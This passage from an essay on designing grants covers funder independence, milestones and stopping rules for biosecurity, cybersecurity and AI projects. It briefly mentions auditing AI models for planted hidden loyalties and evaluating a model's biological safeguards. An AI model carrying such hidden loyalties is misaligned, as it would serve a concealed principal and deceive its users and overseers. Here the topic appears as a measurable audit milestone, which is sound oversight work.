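SecureBio does both kinds of work, and its grant is a useful model. The grant can fund only the detection division, and it places no limits on what anyone at SecureBio may publish. The division that evaluates AI models has separate leadership and budgets. In April, while the grant was pending, the evaluation team published a critical assessment of the biological safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI had paid for the assessment itself, which is a closer tie than the Foundation's grant. The team's criticism is encouraging, though one case cannot rule out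 that it will gradually soften over several years.

Several other protections are practical:

- **A separate body chooses the projects.** OpenAI gave £5.6 million to Britain's Alignment Project, about a fifth of the total, but the UK AI Security Institute oversees the selection.
- **No company supplies too much of the budget.** An evaluator that gets 20% of its income from one company can survive losing it. One that gets 80% probably can't.
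- **The donor pays early.** If several years' money is already in the recipient's account, a donor cannot threaten to withhold it over a bad report.
- **Recipients can choose their tools.** The Foundation's $50 million community fund lets them use any company's products or none, whereas Daybreak credits buy only Daybreak.

These protections may not be enough for checks on concentrated power. An auditor searching for a chief executive's secret loyalties should take no money from the executive's company or from a foundation with nearly the same board.

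### Milestones and stopping rules

Agreeing in advance when to stop can make a risky project much cheaper. Suppose the spray's developer first spends $20 million on an early trial with a 50% chance of success, and spends the other $80 million only if the trial succeeds. The second stage has a 60% chance of success, so the overall chance is still 30%. But average spending falls from $100 million to 20 + (0.5 × 80) = $60 million, and the profit the company needs falls from $333 million to $200 million.

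Good milestones describe a change that somebody outside the project can check. Within a year, SecureBio has to cut the time between collecting a sample and having an actionable result from fourteen days to three. The fast-spreading outbreak in the earlier examples would grow about elevenfold in the eleven days saved. SecureBio also plans to sequence 80 billion fragments a week. Spread over 80 samples, that is a billion each, which is enough to find a Covid-like virus under the best conditions in Grimm and colleagues' study but far too few under the worst.

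A fast system could still miss things, so SecureBio will also test its sensitivity and hire outsiders to look for gaps. A funder could go further and have someone secretly add harmless marker DNA to a few samples, then check how many the system flags within three days.

Weaker measures count activity. For example, OpenAI reported that utilities serving more than half the American population had taken part in one of its meetings. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* observes that this figure measures attendance.

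Suppose a programme gives scanning tools to 500 water companies, trains 2,000 of their staff and finds 10,000 flaws, of which the companies fix only 400. Independent testers can still reach the pump controls at 45 of 50 companies, the same number as a year earlier. The programme would have impressive figures for its annual report but no evidence that it had reduced the risk. It may even have increased the risk, if a thief can steal the list of 9,600 unfixed flaws.

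The foundation could write tests like these into its own grants. The thresholds are illustrative.

| Project | First milestone | Stop or change course if | Outcome to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software repairs | Urgent fixes reach 80% of exposed machines at 20 hospitals within 30 days | Fewer than half have the fixes after six months: stop scanning and hire installers | Share of hospitals where testers can take over an administrator's account |
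| Air filters | Half the schools have filters before winter | A full winter's results rule out a useful benefit | Days that pupils miss through respiratory illness |
| Signed messages | The health ministry's mark survives upload to five large platforms | Most of the platforms still remove it after a year | Share of people who spot a forged order in a test |
| Loyalty audits | Auditors find seven of ten planted loyalties in a blind test | They find fewer than three after two rounds | Share found, and how often auditors accuse a clean model |

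Someone other than the manager should decide whether a project has met a stopping rule, because managers seldom want to close their own projects. The funder should also allow for bad luck. In a mild winter, the filters might look useless only because the trial had too few infections to show an effect. Running the trial for a second winter would then be better than cancelling it.

People who honestly report a failure should not be ruined when their project's funding stops. If the auditors find only two of the ten loyalties, other funders and governments need to know before they rely on such audits. The foundation could promise the team three months' pay after funding stops, provided the team publishes its methods and results.
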